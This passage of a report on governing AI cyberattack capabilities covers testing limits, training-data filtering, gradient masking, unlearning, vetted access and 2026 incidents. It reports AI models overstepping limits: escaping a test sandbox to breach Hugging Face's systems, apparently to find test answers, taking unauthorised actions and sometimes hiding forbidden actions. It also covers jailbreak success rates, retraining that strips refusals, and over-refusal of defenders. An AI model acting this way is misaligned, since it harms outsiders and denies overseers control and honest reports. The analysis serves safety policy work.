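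A larger sample would help with accidents but not much with deliberate attacks. People rarely ask a model for something they know it can't do, so conversations with the old model contain few serious attempts to use the new model's hacking skills. The main study also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and programmers who connect to the models directly, although many capable attackers would probably use those channels. Attackers also choose their requests rather than sending a random sample. If one request in 10 million works, an attacker will look for it and then reuse it.

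OpenAI's method helps a developer predict how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. But a limit on cyberattack capability concerns what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it, and testers still need to test for that directly.

### Is a lower bound enough for a decision?

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way of knowing when they have found all of them. A model that knows part of each step in an attack might also learn the rest from documents it reads along the way. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing can't remove this limit as long as testers judge a model only by its behavior.

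Supporters of testing can accept this and reply that a release decision doesn't need an absolute upper bound. The developer needs to know whether the attackers it worries about are likely to get much more out of the model than its testers did. If the testers work hard and the developer leaves a margin for what they missed, the result can be good enough to act on. METR's guidelines and Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer both take this approach.

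In the earlier example of 50 fully updated products, the developer counted ten successful break-ins as over the limit and three or fewer as safely below it. Suppose the model breaks into three products with 50 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling of the budget has been adding two more. At that rate, an attacker with eight times the budget, or three more doublings, would break into about nine. The developer would have called the model safe, but this attacker would almost reach the limit even without a better scaffold. If the score had instead stayed at three through the last few doublings, the developer could more reasonably leave the margin between three and ten to cover better tools and further training.

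Past experience gives only a rough idea of how large the margin should be. METR's extra work added 8 points, while the better scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo added 66. A margin of 10 points would have covered the first gain but fallen far short of the second. Developers could get a better estimate by paying a second team to try to beat the first team's score on every major model, and publishing how often it succeeds and by how much.

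Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They write that testing for deliberate misuse could work in principle if testers are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. Testers have an advantage over amateurs because they can remove the model's refusals and train it for the task, but they may not match a state's hackers. If somebody steals the parameters or the developer publishes them, attackers can do everything the testers did, with no deadline. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that testing fell well short of the standard required, and AISI's results with larger budgets suggest that many later tests did too.

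A margin is therefore most convincing for a model that stays on well-protected servers and faces attackers with limited money. The developer can also retest that model when better tools appear, and withdraw access if the margin is gone. The margin for an open-weight model has to cover every improvement anyone ever makes.

The reply is weakest for a model that acts on its own. To prevent misuse, testers need to find only what people could get the model to do, but a model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no tester had thought to look for. A test just before release may also come too late to prevent harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

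## Can a dangerous capability be removed or locked away?

When tests show that a model has a dangerous skill, the developer can try to remove the skill, or keep it and control who uses it. The choice matters most if somebody steals the model's parameters. If the model can attack computers but refuses to, the thief can retrain it to stop refusing, whereas a model that never learned how to attack them would first have to be taught.

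Researchers have made real progress on removing dangerous capabilities, but mostly with small models and facts about biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let vetted customers use more of their models' cyberattack capabilities than the public can, which restricts access to those capabilities without removing them.

### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

A developer can prevent a model from learning about a subject by removing documents about it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data.

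The filter has two steps. A simple program looks for technical terms from a list and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92 per cent of documents passed. A small text classifier then checks whether each remaining document is about the dangerous subject. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first step.

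When the filtered models couldn't compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject over 10,000 steps. The filtered models largely resisted this. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

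Even so, 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $150 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. Good training text may be harder to get. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model with a search tool could look up much of what the filter had removed, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that its user could search for it too.

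It is hard to say how well filtering training data would work on a frontier model. Even the unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study scored only about 50 per cent on the standard biology test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They used versions of the test that are harder to guess for their main results. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the filter worked.

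### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filters miss some dangerous documents and throw out many harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of training text, and 0.1 per cent of it is dangerous. A filter that missed 2 per cent of the dangerous text would still let through 200 million tokens of it. Larger models also learn more from each example that gets through.

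Gradient routing leaves the dangerous text in the training data but controls which part of the model learns from it. For each piece of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to improve the model's prediction. Ordinarily, the program then adjusts the whole network. With gradient routing, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and lets dangerous text change only that part. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

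Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tested it on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments connected with virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", then deleted the reserved part and retrained the model on virology. Its loss was still 0.182 higher on text about dangerous biology, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary educational text.

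Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. It handles the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved parameters.
- Some of the harmless text passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
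- All other text trains the whole network as usual.

The unlabelled text includes any dangerous documents that the classifier missed. Shilov and colleagues found that training on these documents still mostly changed the reserved part of the model, because the model was already using that part for the subject.

Researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than one million tokens of it. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest was tiny by current standards.

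Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, masking removed more of this knowledge than filtering did. It also kept more knowledge of chemistry and medicine than a strict filter that dropped all the articles on those subjects. With masking, a developer would need about 5 or 6 per cent more computing than with ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

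These experiments measured how well the models predicted text. The models were too small to be tested on whether they could help anyone do something dangerous.

### Unlearning after training

A developer with a finished model can try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. One such method, circuit breaking, changes the model's internal activity on dangerous text while preserving it on harmless text. It can work well as long as nobody retrains the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it even kept models from using dangerous information placed in the prompt, which filtering couldn't do.

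Unlearning tends to suppress knowledge without erasing it. Circuit breaking quickly wore off when O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text was needed to bring their Wikipedia model up to the level of one with nothing removed, and used an unlearning method called RMU for comparison.

| How they removed the biology | Biology text needed to restore it | As a share of the biology in the original training data |
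|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens | about 10% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens | about 62% |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens | about 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens | about 67% |

The original data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to teach a filtered or masked model the subject almost from scratch. A short reminder was enough to restore the knowledge after unlearning.

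Developers can combine these methods. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by filtering the data and then adding circuit breaking. But the safeguards failed in all of their models when they both retrained the model and put the dangerous information in the prompt.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Other researchers had less success when they filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

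Hacking depends partly on facts, such as the details of known flaws, but much of the skill is ordinary programming. A hacker reads unfamiliar code, looks for a place where it could go wrong, writes a small program to test the idea, and tries again if the test fails. Programmers do the same when they fix their own software. If a developer removed everything hacking depends on from a model, the model would no longer be useful for coding.

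OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. The specialised model did better on one test of building attacks from known flaws and on one of finding new flaws. But the general model did better on a harder attack-building test under the standard limit. It also scored higher on a second test of finding flaws, which OpenAI thinks is because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Much of the skill was therefore already in the general model. These results don't show how much of it came from texts about security, so filtering those texts out of the training data might still have weakened it.

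An attacker would also find it easier to restore hacking skill than dangerous biology knowledge. Useful training text about dangerous biology is scarce and expensive, but hacking challenges and reports on old software flaws are public. The attacker needs few expert examples because they can reward the model for successful break-ins, as testers do. An agent can also read a system's documentation while attacking it, much as the filtered biology models used the abstracts.

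This makes two of the design choices in the earlier worked example look weaker. The imaginary company left accounts of attacks out of its training data and never rewarded the model for breaking into anything, but its limit let testers retrain the model for attacks. A company could check whether these choices help by training two small models on the same code, one without the security material. It would then retrain both on practice attacks and compare how well they attack systems and how well they fix ordinary bugs. If a day's retraining made the two models equally good at attacks, the filter would add little to an argument that the model can't carry them out.

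Filtering may work better for narrow areas of cyberattack knowledge. Control systems in power stations, for example, use specialised equipment that most programmers never encounter. If facts about that equipment are rare in the training data, removing them would be more like removing virology. The developer could then claim only that the model lacked that specialised knowledge, not that it couldn't carry out a cyberattack.

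### Refusals, filters and vetted access

Developers that leave a dangerous capability in the model usually restrict it in several layers, starting with trained refusals and filters on requests and answers. OpenAI also has filters that check the model's internal activity. Staff and automated systems look for misuse afterwards and can close accounts. Developers may relax some of these restrictions for customers whose identity and work they have checked.

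OpenAI started a pilot of this kind in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company was focusing less on restricting what models could do and more on checking who used them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May, it announced a limited preview of a more specialised model in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

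By August the programme, now called Daybreak, had two levels. OpenAI tested how often the models would answer requests for help with advanced attack techniques.

| Access | What the customer gets | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, with further training for security work | 95.0% |

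Switching off the filters made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself refused nearly all of them. Further training then removed most of the refusals. Somebody who stole the parameters of GPT-5.6 Sol could try the same training, so refusals can't support an argument that the model is incapable. The test counted how often a model answered, and those answers may still be wrong.

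Applicants to Daybreak must prove their identity, accept limits on what they may do, and make legal statements about their work. OpenAI monitors how members use the models, and since September it has required individual members to use a physical security key.

Extra checks become more important as the programme grows. Suppose that each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its owner will misuse it or a thief will take it over. The chance of this happening to at least one account in a year is about 18 per cent with 200 accounts and over 99 per cent with 5,000. A developer with a large programme therefore has to assume that some accounts will be misused or stolen, and show that it would notice before this caused serious damage.

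That damage could be considerable. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, which OpenAI also trained to stay within the limits researchers set for it. According to company figures reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026), researchers used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many working Linux attacks as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

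OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. Google has a similar arrangement, Fairwind, that lets vetted defenders use its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the model's restrictions on cyber work.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos show especially clearly how a skill can be separated from its use. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The first public version was Claude Fable 5, which the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw for nearly three weeks in June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

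A customer who gets past Fable's safeguards is therefore using a model with the skills of Mythos. Anyone who steals the parameters of either product gets those skills too. If Mythos is capable of a serious cyberattack, a safety case for Fable can't be based on the claim that the model is incapable of one.

Selective gradient masking could give the two products different knowledge. Shilov and colleagues point out that a single training run yields one version with the dangerous knowledge and another without it, so a developer could give vetted researchers the first and sell the second to everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for filtered models on a developer's own servers, where only trusted users would get a database of the missing information. Both ideas suit biology better than hacking, for the reasons already given. The developer would still have to protect the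 full version, or the database, from theft.

### How much Astra's refusals help

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent.

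That is a substantial improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and an over 99 per cent chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, because ten versions of a trick that doesn't work may all fail, and a trick that works once may keep working until OpenAI fixes it.

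The other layers make repeated attempts harder. Suppose a filter stops nine out of ten of the requests that Astra would have answered, so that only 0.85 per cent of attempts get through. An attacker would have about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 57 per cent chance in a hundred. So the developer has to notice the attacker within the first few dozen attempts and close the account. It also has to make new accounts hard to get, or the attacker will start again.

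An attacker can also divide an attack into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle information from several conversations, and that Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. These measures seem well chosen, but the 91.5 per cent figure doesn't show how well they work. To judge the whole system, outsiders would need to know how many attempts a skilled team made before it first got useful help, and how soon OpenAI noticed.

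### What each method lets a developer claim

| Method | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Inability, for dangers that depend on rare facts, if the model can't look them up | The same, until somebody collects enough text to retrain it |
| Masking and deletion | The same, if the results hold for large models | The same |
| Unlearning | An extra obstacle for people who can't retrain the model | Very little |
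| Refusals and filters | Most misuse fails, and the developer can stop people who keep trying | Almost nothing |
| Vetted access | Only approved people can use the full skill, unless an account or the parameters are stolen | Nothing |

The developer of a hosted cyber model can usually honestly claim at most that its safeguards would stop attackers before they got enough help to cause severe harm. This control argument needs evidence about the whole system, including the security of the parameters. If customers can train their own versions of the model, the developer also has to show that this training doesn't undo the safeguards.

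Users can remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, so its developer can rely only on the model lacking the dangerous capability. For dangerous biology, a developer that filters the training data can argue, for example, that an attacker would need expensive data and more than 300 million tokens of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as useful but not unbreakable, and they tested it on models far weaker than today's best open ones. For hacking, a developer that wants to publish a model's parameters may have to limit the whole model's capabilities.

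### What legitimate users lose

Removing a capability means nobody has to prove who they are, but it also takes the capability away from everyone, including doctors and vaccine researchers. They may lose some related knowledge too, since more than half of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flagged weren't hazardous.

Restrictions leave the skill available to approved users and burden everyone whose work looks suspicious. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. In one example from OpenAI, the public version of GPT-5.5 flagged a request to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw. A defender might need one to check that a repair works.

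Filters block many innocent requests because attackers are rare. Suppose a developer receives a million security questions, and 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest stops 950 harmful questions and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98 per cent of the questions it blocks are legitimate. A stricter filter would catch a few more harmful questions but might block many thousands more legitimate ones.

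OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to be more disruptive at first than it wanted them to be in the long run. They may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and some that don't appear to involve security. Vetting defenders helps only partly. In the August test, defenders approved at the Blue level still got answers to only 2 per cent of the advanced requests, so a team that needed more had to apply again for Red. Until they are approved, defenders must use the public model, while an attacker with a stolen copy faces none of these restrictions.

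## Is release the right point to stop? Mythos Preview and Astra

Refusals, filters and vetted access mostly protect the public once customers can use a model, but by then the model may have existed for months. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore argues that a check at release comes too late.

A check just before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, because they mainly endanger the people who use them. But an AI model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Somebody could steal its parameters, or an employee could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue aims that nobody gave it, during training or while staff use it. METR imagines such a model sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers.

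Some of these dangers are harder to undo than others. If customers misuse a model, the company can withdraw it, and if staff misuse it, the company can lock them out. But once the company has trained the model, someone could steal it, even if nobody is using it.

METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary. It also wants companies to forecast what their models will be able to do, and not to build models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, METR thinks companies should test for dangerous capabilities before many of their own staff use a model. It also thinks they should disclose the dangerous capabilities of unreleased models, since the public bears the risk, although it concedes that secrecy gives some protection against thieves.

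The essay cites no case of an unreleased model doing such harm. Several had occurred by the end of 2026, though none of those described below involved a thief or a malicious employee.

### Mythos Preview's unplanned skill

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company had no written plan for a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and change complex software. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

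If that is right, a developer that never rewards its model for breaking into anything may still end up with a model that can hack. But "explicitly" can be read narrowly, and outsiders can't inspect the list of tasks Anthropic used in training.

In the model's system card, Anthropic writes that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. (Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.) Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

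The review covered the model's behaviour, not its hacking skill, and Anthropic doesn't give the date it noticed that skill. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it wrote that it had been using the model to find zero-days "over the past few weeks". This suggests Anthropic learned how well the model could hack mainly after staff had started using it.

A day was also too short to learn how the model behaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a short test.

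Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved. This supports METR's argument, because a check at release is done on the best-behaved version of a model, after staff have worked with the worse ones. But the incidents also show why a company might let some staff use a model early. Monitored use revealed problems that the review had missed, and Anthropic could then work on them.

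The system card also reports that on rare occasions Anthropic's models took actions they were clearly not allowed to take, and that even more rarely they seemed to have hidden this deliberately. Anthropic also found mistakes late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

### Four months of restricted access

The release gate changed most for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, who could use it only for cybersecurity. The company made this judgement after seeing the results, and a footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

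Anthropic published no measurable condition for ending the restriction. The software developer Willison quotes a passage in which the company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Willison thought this was a reasonable trade-off. When Anthropic expanded the partner programme, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

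On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. The model's system card describes breaking its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The company may have made rapid progress or come to accept a little more risk. Without a standard set in April, outsiders can't easily tell which.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. The public had known about the model for only two months when Fable 5 came out, so he was probably counting from about the time staff began to use it.

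Outside testing by Britain's AISI confirmed part of Anthropic's account. AISI found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models. When testers told the model to attack and gave it access to a vulnerable network, it could carry out a multi-stage attack.

It is harder to show that the restriction prevented any harm. Epoch AI describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is some evidence that a public launch can go well. But GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and attackers may need months to make full use of a new tool. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without the safeguards it later built.

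### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent. It didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards that protect its public products to see the most the models could do. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. METR's essay had been right about where such harm could begin, but the models' aim was much narrower than the sabotage the essay described.

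One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was more capable, and OpenAI (2026) described it as a research prototype it had never intended to release, so no gate at release could have applied to it. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. So OpenAI's customers may have been using a reasonably safe product while its own researchers were running the same model in a much more dangerous way.

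OpenAI had partly anticipated METR's argument in its policy. Once a model under development reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". But it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models, only as High, a level at which the policy mainly concerns release. This suggests that OpenAI had set the threshold for requiring safeguards during development too high.

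OpenAI had also misjudged which of its activities were the riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and on staff's everyday use of its best models. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

The attack also shows a problem with METR's advice to test earlier. Because testers remove a model's safeguards and push it as hard as they can, the test may be the most dangerous moment in its development so far. Earlier testing reduces risk only if the test environment can contain the kind of model that worries the testers. METR had also asked for better security and monitoring inside companies, and in this case those mattered more than when the test took place.

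Anthropic had the same difficulty. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes incidents the company disclosed in July, again involving models running without their usual cyber safeguards. In one, an outside organisation misconfigured its test environment, which gave the model internet access. In another, AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions nobody had authorised. Independent testers can make a result more believable, but they need containment as much as developers do.

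Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning. Anthropic had previously argued that it didn't immediately need to pause because of advancing capabilities, as long as it followed its safety rules. It made these changes because of the incidents, although no threshold had required it to stop.

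### What OpenAI's first account left out

OpenAI's first description of the attack was incomplete. A week later, the company added that its models had also used accounts on four other online services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. In the meantime, AI executives called for more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

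That was a fair reason to wait, since a company shouldn't guess about what its models did. OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. But outsiders learned of the attack within days partly because Hugging Face had noticed it and spoken up. OpenAI's security team had also detected the activity, but if Hugging Face had missed it, OpenAI could have chosen when to tell the public. When a harmful action stays inside a company's network, there is no outside victim to report it.

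### Astra from first warning to release

Seventeen days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, it had a new problem with Astra, which had not been involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, and paused work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
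| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had specified more in advance than Anthropic had for Mythos Preview. It had set a loosely worded threshold for cyberattack and had promised what it would do if a model crossed it. It acted on the first warning without waiting for proof, which is the more cautious way to apply a threshold.

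ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI was concerned that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

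Specialists then directed Astra at a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. These results are stronger evidence of this skill than the perfect score, because nobody could have put the answers in the training data. However, OpenAI's definition refers to "many" systems, and these results cover only two. Either the company chose to be cautious or it relied on further evidence that it didn't describe.

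How much of the delay was due to the threshold is unclear. OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks in the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier in the week of 7 August that the company was already slowing its testing to improve security. Astra therefore doesn't clearly show whether a threshold alone can make a company stop. OpenAI directly linked three measures to the Critical finding: tighter isolation for work on Astra, monitoring whenever the model used tools, and more limited access to its cyber skills at launch.

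These measures were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covered, though this varied a lot. At that rate, a company spending $500 million to run its models for research would spend another $100 million on monitoring them. Unlike a gate, which a model has to pass only once, monitoring costs money for as long as the work continues, so the company will always have a reason to cut back on it.

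### The decision to release Astra

Before release, OpenAI needed evidence about whether customers would misuse Astra and whether the model would cause harm by itself. For misuse, it relied partly on the improved refusals, though some jailbreaks still got past them. For the model's own behaviour, it built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with tasks so hard that the model might try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them.

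GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The difference matters because this behaviour had just caused real harm. But as with tests of hacking skill, finding no attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, a model given 1,000 similar tasks a day might make 30 attempts daily. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

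Under OpenAI's policy, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for the company or sit on its board. The policy doesn't state what would count as enough evidence. Outsiders can check some of the published test results, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have waited longer if its evidence had been somewhat worse.

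Astra reached the public less than four weeks after the first warning and two days after OpenAI announced that it was Critical. The threshold changed how OpenAI built and sold the model but did not stop OpenAI from making it. The ceiling in the earlier worked example would have barred the sale of a model that took over a fully updated network, even with better filters. Supporters of OpenAI's approach would point out that the release gave defenders a powerful new tool, under much stricter conditions than in July.

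Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was also uneasy, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and release, because recent progress required a broader approach, but it still approved Astra under the existing framework. OpenAI should rewrite its rules after learning this much from an accident, but releasing the most dangerous model so far under rules it has already called too narrow is awkward.

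### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for regulating frontier AI and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. This included three delays. Some news reports treated them as one pause in releasing a model, but they belong to different stages of development:

- Before training, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of the parameters and the model's alignment.
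- Before full internal use, it limited what staff could do with a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- Before release, it held back new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models.

The delay to pretraining comes closest of these cases to what METR had asked for. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time, so it waited before creating a model that thieves could steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

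Anthropic had set this condition only recently. It had dropped its commitment to pause in its February policy. In his paragraph on the delay, Amodei names no test that the new security must pass, so the company itself judges when it is "satisfied". In the same essay, he favoured laws "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He was therefore asking for a firmer rule than his company was following.

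Outsiders also can't see how much a company gives up by delaying pretraining. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. That is a reason for some trust, but records of how Anthropic used its chips would be better evidence.

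Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably not take so many people off building models. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, so it doesn't seem to have put off investors, though the shares may have risen for other reasons.

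Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period at a stage that other policies mostly ignore. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

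METR needs at least one or two weeks for a full set of tests, so a 14-day wait allows about one round, with little time to act on the results. Experience with Mythos Preview also suggests that some bad behaviour appears only after weeks of real work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough to notice such problems, provided staff used the model for other tasks under monitoring during that time.

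The longer wait would also leave a company much further behind its competitors. On METR's latest trend, the length of tasks the best public models can complete grows by about 9 per cent in 14 days, 30 per cent in six weeks and 77 per cent in 90 days. These figures roughly indicate how far the rest of the field could advance while one company waited.

### What a gate can prevent at each stage

The 2026 cases suggest adding a stage that release policies often leave out, the moment before testers switch off a model's safeguards.

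| Gate | What it can prevent | What it can miss | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Any harm from the new model, including theft | Skills that nobody forecast | Anthropic's delay from November to January |
| Before tests without safeguards | Harm to outsiders from the test itself | Misuse by staff or customers | None before the attack on Hugging Face; OpenAI added stricter isolation afterwards |
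| Before wide internal use | Damage to company systems, and misuse by staff | Theft, and behaviour that takes weeks to appear | The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview |
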